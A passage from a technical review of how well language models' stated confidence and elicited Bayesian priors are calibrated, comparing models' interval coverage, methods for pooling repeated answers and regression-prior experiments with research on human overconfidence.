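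### Stated confidence inside small models

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced stated confidence to components of two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers selected wrong answers that had received high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where confidence then fell sharply. They then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the difference in confidence.

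Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each network removed 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high confidence ratings over low ones. In Qwen, only about three of the ten most important components for this preference were also among the ten most important for retrieving the fact itself. Replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer lowered the preference by 7.7 units, compared with 8.5 for replacing it with the right one. In these cases, the model's confidence seems to have depended on whether the answer was its own, and hardly at all on whether it was correct.

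The selection of cases limits this conclusion. In other cases, the correct answer raised confidence through a different set of components. The experiment also concerns a single score for a finished answer, whereas a prior expresses uncertainty through its width. The same components might make a model state narrow intervals, and researchers could test this by weakening them while the model states quantiles. If the outer quantiles moved apart and the median did not change, the two kinds of overconfidence would have a common cause.

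### People construct beliefs too

People may not have ready-made distributions either. The engineer in the probability encoding manual changed his estimate during the interview, and the marketing man gave two different widths for the same sales forecast. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* cites reviews of economic experiments which emphasise that validating people's stated beliefs is difficult and perhaps not even well defined, because nobody can observe a belief and asking about it may shape it. If the first premise requires a complete distribution to exist before the interview, it is doubtful for surgeons too.

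Experimenters often judge an elicitation method by how well the stated beliefs predict what people later do. This is a weaker standard, since it doesn't require the belief to have existed before it was elicited. The strongest models come close to meeting it on yes-or-no questions. The standard is also easier to apply to a model than to a person. Asking a person for a probability can change her later choice, but an analyst can ask a model for its probability and its decision in separate conversations.

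A person keeps a revised belief after the interview, but a model's revision is normally lost when the conversation ends. An analyst who wants the model to act on its stated prior should include the reasoning behind that prior in later prompts.

### Faithful reports and calibrated ones

A faithful report can be miscalibrated, as the overconfident surgeon's was. A model can also state a calibrated prior that it doesn't use. Suppose the errors in a model's central estimates of infection rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the model states priors with that same standard deviation. If its predictions after seeing new data imply priors with a standard deviation of 2 points, its stated intervals have the right coverage, but its reports are unfaithful.

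Such a model might be calibrated by accident, because it always states a conventional width that happens to suit this subject. It might also be calibrated by training, if its developers used questions with known answers to adjust its stated widths without changing its other behaviour. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they weakened the ten most important components. On one set of questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.02. But a simple formula that adjusts the stated scores without changing the model did better in all four comparisons they report. Such a formula corrects the scores without making them a better account of what guides the model. Likewise, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* reports that the diagnoses still contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, even after recalibration.

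In AutoElicit, the stated prior goes into a separate statistical model and the language model takes no further part, so the analyst needs the stated prior to be calibrated but doesn't need it to match the one the language model would use itself. Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's stated priors fitted real cases better than a standard normal prior on all five medical problems, while its implicit priors did not. If the language model will itself decide which patients to test, the analyst needs both properties, because the model could state a well-calibrated risk of 12% for a patient and still act as if the risk were 30%.

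## Overconfidence in people and in models

An analyst who knows that a surgeon's intervals are too narrow can widen them, but this works only if the surgeon errs in the same direction from one question to the next. That is the second premise of the methods for eliciting priors from people, and decades of psychological evidence support it for people's intervals. Language models' intervals also contain the truth far too rarely, but models may err for different reasons, and the same remedies may not help.

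Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three errors: overrating your own performance, wrongly believing you are better than others, and being too sure that you know the truth. Only the third makes a prior too narrow. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined how people overrate their own performance, which means much of the research has little to do with intervals.

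### How often people's intervals miss

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran some of the best-known early experiments on intervals. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes how they asked people directly for quantiles, such as quartiles, of quantities those people could only estimate.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, review this and later work and report that people's 90% intervals usually contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa also tried to train people to do better, which McKenzie and colleagues cite as evidence that such training has had only modest success. Long practice can help more. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that it reduces overconfidence when the feedback is immediate and unambiguous, but few people ever get such feedback.

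The direction of people's errors depends on the task. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1976) reviews experiments in which people revise a probability after seeing evidence. They revise too little when the evidence is a handful of poker chips from a bag, but too much when one inference rests on another. For example, a doctor may infer the state of a patient's lungs from the sound of a tapped chest, then infer a disease from the state of the lungs, and forget that the first inference could be wrong. So people's intervals are reliably too narrow for one kind of question, but this doesn't show that people are overconfident in general.

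### Experts

Most of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and experts might do better in their own field. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 quantities about the technology industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert on one set and inexperienced on the other.

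The experts' intervals were closer to the truth than the novices' but also narrower, so the two groups were about equally overconfident. In a second experiment, both groups expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

These experts knew the subject but did not estimate such figures for a living. The table adds results for people answering questions in their own profession. Most of these results come from McKenzie and colleagues' review. The last row comes from a study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*. Experts in that study gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, then rated their confidence in the range.

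| Respondents | Stated probability | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in advertising, oil and investment | 90% or 95% | 40% to 60% |
| Currency forecasters, up to a week ahead | 90% | 40% to 56% |
| Auditors estimating account balances | 98% | 93% |
| Experts using the four-step procedure | 80% | 68% |

The auditors came closest to calibration, but the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so their profession may not explain the result. They also tended to be underconfident in their 50% and 80% intervals, so widening all their intervals because experts are usually overconfident would have made some of them worse.

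### The form of the question

Soll and Klayman showed in 2004 that the way an analyst asks for an interval affects its coverage. When people gave an 80% interval in one step, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they gave the two bounds separately, each with a 90% chance of being on the right side of the truth, coverage rose to 57%. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes their explanation that thinking about each bound separately brings more evidence to mind.

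A more thorough approach makes people consider every possible outcome. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to forecast the high temperature one month ahead. Participants divided 100% probability among nine temperature ranges that covered all possibilities, and the researchers calculated a 90% interval from each answer. These intervals contained the actual temperature 88% of the time. The figure was 74% both when the same people stated a 90% interval directly and when they gave separate 5% and 95% quantiles.

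The actual highs were all between 67°F and 73°F, so these rates depend on very few distinct outcomes. Another of their experiments had 334 participants and 16 different true values, the years in which 20th-century American presidents were first elected. Intervals calculated from probabilities for each decade contained the right year 77% of the time, compared with 54% for intervals that people stated directly. The calculated intervals were also twice as wide, at 36 years instead of 18, and their midpoints were no closer to the truth, so the method made people more cautious but no better informed.

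Part of the extra width depends on how finely the analyst divides the possible values into ranges. In another temperature experiment, people shown 20 ranges gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, while people shown 10 did so for 4.2. Doubling the number of ranges offered less than doubled the number used, so finer divisions produced narrower distributions.

But the method seems to change how people think as well as how they answer. Participants' directly stated intervals for the presidents averaged 15.6 years when given before the decade questions and 20.8 years when given after them.

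### Small samples from memory

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) explains narrow intervals by the small samples people draw from memory, without assuming that people like to feel certain. Someone estimating the population of Burma, for example, recalls a few other Asian countries and treats the spread of their populations as the spread for all Asian countries. Her memories may be accurate and unbiased, but there are too few of them.

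If she recalls five countries and wants an interval that is certain to contain the answer, she uses the smallest and largest of the five populations. Now put Burma in line with the other five, in order of size. If nothing marks Burma out, it is equally likely to take any of the six places, and it lies outside her interval if it comes first or last. With n countries in memory, the coverage of such an interval is:

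coverage = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Suppose someone estimates a country's population by recalling the populations of other countries at random and taking the range from the smallest to the largest. That range has a 50% chance of containing the true value if she recalls three countries and a 67% chance if she recalls five, and she would need 19 to reach 90%. Hansson and colleagues simulated this process with the populations of 188 countries. With three countries in memory, about half of the intervals that were supposed to be certain contained the true value.

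A small sample causes much less overconfidence when someone else supplies the interval. If an analyst asks an expert how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, the expert can recall five countries and report the fraction whose populations fall within that range. The fraction will be noisy, but on average it will be nearly right. The theory therefore predicts that people will be very overconfident when they produce their own intervals but hardly overconfident when they judge the probability of an interval they are given.

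Hansson and colleagues tested this by having 20 students produce intervals for countries' populations and 20 others judge the probability that those intervals were right. As predicted, the overconfidence nearly disappeared when people judged the intervals. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports the same result in two more experiments, and *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) develops the theory further. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a study in which participants produced 90% intervals and later gave those same intervals a much lower chance of being right, such as 50%.

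This supports Stael von Holstein and Matheson's preference for the probability wheel, where the interviewer chooses a value and the expert judges it. It may also explain why the marketing man in their interview gave a narrower distribution when he had to produce his own quartiles.

### Models' intervals for survey statistics

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, no model's 95% intervals reached 45% coverage. Two of the eleven models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, answer without reasoning at length first. They were about as overconfident as the nine that can, so long reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of the narrow intervals.

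The prompt's wording may also have lowered coverage, by leading models to misread it as a request for only sampling error. A rough calculation shows that this misreading alone could produce coverage in the range the study found. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value, or about 9 percentage points for a condition that affects 40% of people. For such a condition, a survey of 500 people would have a 95% confidence interval extending about 4 points either side of the estimate. A model as accurate as Opus that gave this interval would miss the true value more than half the time.

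But wording probably doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, because OpenEstimate gave clearer instructions and models were still overconfident about finance and health. An analyst could check this by repeating the 400 questions but asking for a range that the model is 95% sure contains the true percentage.

The models' coverage might also have been even lower if they had answered every question. Most of their unusable replies were refusals or requests for clarification, and some models answered fewer questions at low effort, apparently skipping harder ones.

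On the US health survey, where the models guessed too low, they beat a flat guess of 50% on 97.5% of questions about rare conditions but on only 57.8% of questions about common ones. The gap is partly because the flat guess is easier to beat when the true figure is far from 50%. Any estimate below 50% beats it if the true figure is 10%, but only estimates between 50% and 70% do if the true figure is 60%. The models' low median estimate is better evidence of a bias towards low figures, though the older models in OpenEstimate erred towards high ones.

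### When the requested probability rises

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested language models on estimation problems unrelated to survey sampling. Their test, FermiEval, uses problems from a school science competition, such as estimating how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a whole power of ten, in this case 10¹³. They asked the models for intervals at several confidence levels, from 90% to 99.8%.

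Their main results are for three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model that the paper calls Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another. They also tested three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. All of them were overconfident. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the coverage figures do not measure current systems.

The commercial models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. Each interval had to start and end at whole powers of ten, and the prompt asked for at least the stated probability between them. A calibrated respondent who rounded outwards to meet these requirements would have intervals that contain the answer slightly more than 99% of the time, so the rounding can't explain the shortfall.

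Coverage also barely changed when the researchers asked for higher confidence levels. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the third column shows what coverage would have been if the model's errors had been normally distributed and its intervals had widened with the confidence level as they do in a normal distribution.

| Requested probability | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage with normal widening | Coverage using token probabilities |
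|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 71% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% | 90% |

If the model had calculated its intervals from one normal distribution that was too narrow, coverage should have risen by about 20 points. It did not, which counts against the idea that models start from a named distribution and calculate whatever quantiles the analyst requests, at least for a small model answering this kind of question. It also means asking for a 99% interval is not a way to get a good 90% interval.

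The last column comes from a different method. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reply with just a whole number, and used the probabilities it gave to the 20 most likely first tokens (the pieces of text from which a model builds its reply) to get a distribution over powers of ten. They then added powers, starting with the most probable, until the total probability reached the requested level.

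The improved coverage suggests that the model's possible answers were more varied than its stated intervals implied. On the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses and where lower is better, intervals from the token probabilities did better than stated intervals at 95% and 99% but worse at 90% (33.3 against 27.9). They still fell well short of 99% coverage. Epstein and colleagues could test only GPT-4o-mini this way, because the other companies' interfaces did not supply enough token probabilities.

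### Easy and hard questions

Token probabilities looked less useful in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). For GPT-4o and two Llama models, they tended to be higher than the models' stated confidence and were usually slightly worse calibrated. This is probably because the models reasoned before answering. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, it is almost certain to choose C next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In FermiEval, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini wrote nothing before giving its number.

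Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice, true-or-false and estimation questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answers an 88% chance of being right, and 79% of those answers were right. But these averages combine large errors in opposite directions. The table compares two OpenAI models, of which only o3 reasons at length before answering.

| Questions | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: confidence | o3: correct | o3: confidence |
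|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Reading passages | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| School science | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on the reading passages. The o3 model was underconfident on all four sets, so a correction based on GPT-4o's logic puzzles would have made o3's underconfidence much worse. For confidence in a chosen answer, the second premise therefore fails even for two models from the same company.

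People show a similar pattern, known as the hard–easy effect, in which they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues took this human comparison from earlier research rather than testing people themselves. Models could resemble people in this way without thinking like them, because any respondent whose confidence changes less than his accuracy, for whatever reason, will show the effect. For example, someone who always says 80% will look overconfident on questions he gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on questions he gets right 95% of the time.

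The researchers wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the correct probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the correct figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when the correct figure was 92.0%.

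The five reasoning models did much better than the six others. Their average confidence was 53.5%, close to the correct 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against a correct 52.8%. Some of this success may come from memory. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the replies, and found strong evidence that about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used specific figures from the life tables.

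LifeEval also tests a different kind of uncertainty from the kind most priors express. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a chance outcome, such as a coin flip, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Lifespans involve the first kind, because they would vary even if the model knew the life tables perfectly. A prior for one hospital's true infection rate is wide because the respondent doesn't know the rate. A model could therefore do well on LifeEval and still be overconfident about a hospital's infection rate.

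### Two explanations that predict the same coverage

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but sees only part of it at a time. They call this the perception tunnel. In each reply, the model uses a randomly placed slice that contains a share β of the total probability, and it treats the slice as if it were the whole distribution. An interval that should contain a share c of the probability then contains only:

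coverage = c × β

This assumes that the full distribution is calibrated. With β at 0.65, the formula gives coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% for requested levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was fairly close, at 63%, 59% and 64%.

But the theory of small samples predicts almost the same thing. Suppose a respondent draws on five remembered cases. His 100% interval runs from the lowest to the highest and covers 67% of new cases. His 50% interval runs from the second lowest to the second highest and covers 33%. A perception tunnel with β = 2/3 gives the same percentages. An analyst who knew only how often the intervals contained the truth could not tell which process had produced them.

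The two theories make different predictions about how a model judges intervals. Suppose a model gives an interval with 100% confidence, and the analyst asks in a new conversation how likely that interval is to contain the answer. If the model draws five new cases, its estimate will average 67%, which is correct, so the overconfidence should vanish. With a perception tunnel, the new slice will overlap heavily with the old one. When β is two thirds, the average overlap is five sixths of a slice, so the estimate will average 83% and the overconfidence should only halve.

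An analyst could also ask the model to list 19 comparable cases before it states an interval. If its intervals are narrow because it considers too few examples, the list should widen them considerably. The perception tunnel explanation gives no particular reason to expect wider intervals, although the list might change the model's estimate in other ways.

The tunnel theory makes a further prediction about repeated answers. Suppose the full distribution for a hospital's infection rate has a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the model gives 90% intervals with β at 0.65. One reply might run from 4.3% to 8.6% and another from 7.4% to 11.7%. The lower ends would be spread evenly, in terms of probability, between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of the full distribution. One twentieth of the way along that range is:

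0.0325 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05

So the 5% quantile of the stated lower ends is the 5% quantile of the full distribution, and the same argument applies to the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove this for any β. They did not check it by asking a model the same question many times, so the main evidence for the theory is the flat coverage, which small samples would explain equally well.

They also suggest that written reasoning narrows the range of answers a model considers by leading it towards one. The other studies don't fit a simple version of this idea. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, more reasoning made intervals slightly wider relative to the estimates, and in LifeEval the reasoning models were better calibrated.

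Models may also be overconfident for reasons that have no equivalent in either theory. Michael and colleagues mention that developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people may prefer answers that sound sure. A model might also learn the usual width of intervals from published research, where most intervals describe sampling error. It would then give narrow intervals even for a subject it knows little about, because it would be copying the usual width instead of using what it recalled about the subject.

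### Which human remedies to try

People are less overconfident when they judge an interval than when they produce one, and asking a model to judge intervals is the most promising remedy to test. The analyst can propose a wide range for the infection rate, ask the model in a separate conversation how likely the true rate is to fall inside it, and adjust the range until the answer is 90%. This avoids the problem if the model is overconfident because it learned to produce intervals that are too narrow. But if the cause is training that rewards a confident tone, the model may give every range too high a probability.

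Asking a model to assign a probability to every possible range is also easy to try, but an improvement would be harder to interpret. Some models pull each probability towards one half, which would flatten the distribution and raise coverage even if the model had not considered the extreme outcomes. It would also widen priors that were already wide enough. Repeating the question with 10 ranges and then 20 would show how much of the width comes from the number of ranges.

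People in Soll and Klayman's experiment were less overconfident when asked for each bound of an interval separately, but in OpenEstimate it made little difference whether models gave their priors as parameters or quantiles. If people improve because each question starts a new search of memory, a model may gain nothing from answering both questions in the same reply, so asking for each bound in a separate conversation would be a fairer test.

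Gathering more evidence can make a model's estimates less accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* includes a small experiment in which models could search the web before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but with only 32 matched questions the improvement was not statistically significant. The comparison measured accuracy, so searching might still have made the intervals better reflect the size of the models' errors.

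Haran and colleagues found that people kept giving wider intervals after answering the decade questions. This lasting benefit is the least likely to carry over to models, because a model normally starts each conversation afresh. An analyst who finds a format that works would have to use it for every prior, and check its coverage again whenever the model or the subject changes.

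## Repeated answers and panels of models

If an analyst asks only one surgeon about an infection rate, that surgeon's mistakes carry over into the prior. Protocols for human experts therefore often have the analyst question several people and combine their distributions. This is very easy to do with language models. The analyst can ask one model the same question 20 times, reword the question, or ask models from several companies. The extra answers are more useful when their errors differ.

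### Averaging and multiplying

Suppose two surgeons state normal priors for one hospital's infection rate. Both have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but one is centred on 7% and the other on 10%. The simplest way to combine them is to average the two curves, as AutoElicit does with its 100 priors. The result has a mean of 8.5% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is wider than either prior because the surgeons disagree.

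The other usual way is to multiply the curves p_k and rescale the result so that its total probability is one:

p(θ) ∝ Π p_k(θ)

Multiplying the two priors gives a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Bayes' rule requires multiplying if each surgeon has learned from separate evidence, such as different patients, because the probability of seeing both sets of evidence at a given infection rate is then the product of the two separate probabilities. But if both surgeons got their figures from the same report, multiplying counts that report twice. For normal priors of fixed width, multiplying also gives the same standard deviation however far apart the means are. If the surgeons had said 4% and 13%, averaging would give a standard deviation of 4.9 points, but multiplying would still give 1.4.

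Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, proposes a milder form of multiplication for combining priors from several language models. Each prior is first raised to a power w_k, and the powers add up to one:

p(θ) ∝ Π p_k(θ)^(w_k)

With powers of one half, the two surgeons' combined prior has a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as each surgeon's own prior. Twenty identical priors would also combine into the same prior, so repetition alone creates no false certainty. Huang's main reason for the method is that the group reaches the same posterior whether it combines its priors before seeing new data or updates them separately and combines them afterwards. Plain multiplication can give different posteriors, because updating each prior first would count the data once per model.

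In Huang's demonstration, one prompt hinted that a coin favoured heads and another that it favoured tails. The resulting priors had standard deviations of 0.249 and 0.233. The combined prior has a standard deviation of 0.242, between the two, although Huang describes it as slightly broader than both. Like plain multiplication, the method does not widen a normal prior when the sources disagree.

### Twenty answers with the information of one

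Suppose a model's answers about infection rates have errors with a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two answers to the same question have a correlation ρ. If the analyst averages K answers, the variance of the error is:

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and 20 answers cut the variance to σ²/20. If ρ is 0.95, they cut it only to 0.9525σ², so they hold as much information as 20/19.05, or 1.05, independent answers. Even an unlimited number would hold only as much as 1/0.95, or 1.053, independent answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

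Multiplying the 20 distributions nevertheless divides the stated standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5. If σ is 2 points and every answer correctly states a standard deviation of 2 points, the product states 0.45, while the error of its centre has a standard deviation of 1.95. Its 95% interval extends 0.88 points either side of the centre, and the chance that it contains the true rate is:

P(|Z| < 0.88/1.95) = P(|Z| < 0.45) ≈ 0.35

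Here Z is a standard normal variable. The table compares the methods.

| Prior | Stated standard deviation when ρ = 0.95 | Coverage of 95% intervals when ρ = 0.95 | Coverage when errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2.0 points | 95% | 95% |
| 20 answers, averaged | 2.0 points | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 20 answers, multiplied with powers of 1/20 | 2.0 points | 96% | nearly 100% |
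| 20 answers, multiplied | 0.45 points | 35% | 95% |

Averaging also has a drawback, because the averaged prior would be far wider than necessary if the errors were independent. The right method depends on ρ, which an analyst can't work out from the answers alone because an error shared by all the answers doesn't affect the differences between them.

For the same reason, the spread of repeated answers shows only how consistent they are and is a poor measure of how far they may be from the truth. In this example, the shared part of the error accounts for 95% of its variance and the part that changes from answer to answer accounts for 5%, so the 20 answers would typically have a standard deviation of 2 × √0.05, or 0.45 points. An analyst who used that spread as the prior's width would again get intervals that contain the truth about 35% of the time.

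### Shared errors in practice

Zou and Liu measured the correlation on regression problems. They told the model that it was an expert statistician who could not see the data, and that all variables had a standard deviation of one. They asked for normal priors "reflecting your best guess of sign and magnitude", with a sentence of reasoning for each. They did not explain how much uncertainty each prior's standard deviation should express, or that each coefficient is an effect with the other variables held fixed.

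For each answer, they subtracted the true coefficients from the prior means to get a list of errors, then correlated the lists from different answers. Across all the answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the dataset. For answers to different wordings of the prompt, it was between 0.92 and 0.99. Switching to another company's model hardly lowered the correlation, which was between 0.89 and 0.99 for Claude's errors and Gemini's.

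Two respondents' errors can be highly correlated just because both guess close to zero. If true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the respondents make unrelated guesses around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, mostly because both missed the same large effects. But the models' prior means were also very similar, with average correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, so the models really were giving much the same answers. Although 98% of the means were multiples of 0.05, the error correlations barely changed when Zou and Liu added small random amounts to undo the rounding.

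The average of the prior means from 20 answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was no closer to the true coefficients than the prior means from a single answer. The table gives the distance after averaging and what it would have been if the errors had been independent.

| Dataset | One answer | Average of 20 | Average of 20 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (simulated outcomes) | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
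| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Random coefficients | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the same answers together made the priors badly overconfident. On the diabetes data, coverage of 90% intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20. On the California data, it fell from 42% to 0%. Averaging them kept coverage roughly constant.

Rewording the prompt, as Capstick and colleagues did in AutoElicit, was no more reliable. When Zou and Liu averaged 60 answers to 20 rewordings, the distance was larger than with the original prompt on the California data and on recent New York house sales, but slightly smaller on the diabetes data. Changing the model made more difference than adding answers. On the California data, the newer Gemini 3 Flash was 0.67 from the true coefficients, compared with about 1.10 for the other two models. Its errors still had a correlation of 0.96 with theirs, so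 its mistakes were smaller but in the same direction.

A more careful method assumes that each model has its own bias and that repeated answers from one model do not reduce the uncertainty about that bias. When Zou and Liu gave this method the true size of the biases in a simulation, its 90% intervals kept their 90% coverage. But when they applied it to Gemini's 20 real answers on the diabetes data, coverage still fell from 64% to 12%. The method estimates bias from differences between models, so it cannot do this with only one model. Even with several models, it would miss an error they all share.

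Most of these results rest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that gives coarse answers, as Zou and Liu acknowledge. It produced all the 20-answer series, all the answers to reworded prompts and all the priors for the 18 outside problems. Claude Opus 4.7, the only frontier model they used, gave just three answers on each of five datasets. Zou and Liu used one style of prompt and did not measure error correlations between frontier models from different companies. Those correlations could be lower among today's best models, though the next kind of error would tend to make those models agree too.

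### Single effects and joint effects

The models' habit of giving each variable's effect taken alone accounts for much of the shared error on the California data. An example with two variables shows how large this error can be. Suppose house prices depend on floor area and number of rooms, all three measured in standard deviations:

price = 0.6 × area − 0.2 × rooms + noise

The coefficient for rooms is negative because, at a given floor area, more rooms means smaller ones. Suppose also that area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8. Someone who compares prices only by number of rooms is then also comparing small houses with large ones, and will find an effect of:

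−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.28

Likewise, the effect of area alone is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.44. A model trained on many descriptions of the housing market may well give 0.28 for the coefficient of rooms, with a standard deviation of 0.15, because houses with more rooms cost more. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.57 and misses the true coefficient, −0.2. Another model trained on similar descriptions will miss it in the same direction, and so will the answers to every reworded prompt.

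An analyst who knows the correlation could try to convert single effects into joint ones. With exact values this works, because:

(0.28 − 0.8 × 0.44) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.2

But the conversion magnifies small errors. If the model rounds its answers to 0.5 for area and 0.2 for rooms, the converted effects are 0.94 and −0.56, so errors of less than 0.1 grow to more than 0.3. When Zou and Liu applied the conversion to real answers, predictions got worse on every benchmark. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem either. They gave the small Gemini model the full table of correlations and told it to hold the other variables fixed, but on the real California data its answers still followed the single effects.

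When Zou and Liu removed the part of the error that lay in this direction, the correlations between models on the simulated California data fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. But on a test with randomly drawn coefficients, the correlations stayed at 0.96 or above after the same correction, so the explanation doesn't cover every case. On the diabetes data, the direction of the supposed mismatch was too unstable to support a firm conclusion.

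### The stated widths

Zou and Liu elicited 95% intervals from models. The share of true coefficients that fell within these intervals ranged from 10% to 100% and depended heavily on the dataset. The table shows how many fell within them.

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (simulated outcomes) | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Diabetes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
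| Breast cancer | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Random coefficients | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Each figure comes from at most ten coefficients whose errors are probably related, so the large differences between datasets are better evidence than any single figure. All three models did well on diabetes and badly on breast cancer, so no single widening factor would have suited both datasets.

### What the priors did for predictions

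A prior with these faults can still improve predictions if the analyst has very little data. Zou and Liu fitted each regression to 20 randomly chosen cases and predicted the rest, repeating this many times. They compared these predictions with those from the best of several standard priors centred on zero, which assume no effect until the data show one.

They also tried keeping the model's means while letting the data set a common width for the prior. The method chooses the width under which the observed data would be most probable. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated variables, the calculation is:

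prior variance = average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's means − variance due to noise

For example, if the average squared gap is 0.09 and noise accounts for 0.05 of it, the prior has a variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A model whose means are far from the data gets a wide prior with little influence.

The next table shows the change in prediction error, so negative numbers are improvements. The New York priors come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the others from Claude Opus 4.7, unless marked otherwise.

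| Problem | Model's own width | Width set by the data |
|---|---|---|
| New York house sales | −5.8% | −5.1% |
| California (simulated outcomes) | −3.2% | −0.8% |
| Diabetes | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| California (real outcomes) | +25.1% | +25.8% |
| Random coefficients | +15.1% | +3.7% |
| Breast cancer, Claude | −11.5% | not reported |
| Breast cancer, Gemini | +15.9% | not reported |

The diabetes change is too small to distinguish from zero. Memorised sales can't explain the New York gain, because those sales took place after the models' training. That gain shrank to 2.2% with 50 cases and disappeared by 100 cases. The poor result on the real California data comes from a few extreme cases. On the rest, Claude's prior gave slightly better predictions than any of the standard priors.

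On the 18 outside problems, the six improvements ranged from 1.7% to 7.4%, while the four losses were larger, from 8.8% to 57%. Two of the losses were on artificial datasets whose descriptions had little to do with how the data were generated, so priors based on those descriptions were bound to be misleading.

Letting the data set the prior's width reduced the worst losses. The 57% loss shrank to 1.9%, and a loss of 17.5% on air quality data shrank to 4.3%. On the test with random coefficients, the method cut the harm about fourfold compared with a standard normal prior. But it also reduced gains when the model's means were good, and on one problem a gain of 7.4% fell to 1.5%. Zou and Liu had more success with a mixture of the model's prior and a vague one, weighted by how well each explained the data. Across the outside problems, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5% above that of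 the best policy they compared it with.

Intervals were not better calibrated even when predictions improved. With 20 cases, 90% posterior intervals for the coefficients had coverage of 60% to 81% with Claude's or Gemini's own prior widths, and only 33% to 71% when the data determined the width. A standard normal prior reached 90% to 94%. The formula may partly explain this. If the estimates from the data happen to fall closer to the model's means than expected from noise alone, the calculated variance is zero or negative, and the method treats the means as certain. An analyst who mainly wants predictions might accept that risk, but it is too great for one who wants to know how uncertain an effect is.

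### When two models give the same prior

Riegler and colleagues asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for priors on two larger datasets, one of 303 heart patients and one of 1,030 concrete samples. They used a much longer prompt than Zou and Liu did, telling the models to simulate looking up the literature, propose at least two sets of priors, justify every number and say how much confidence each set deserved.

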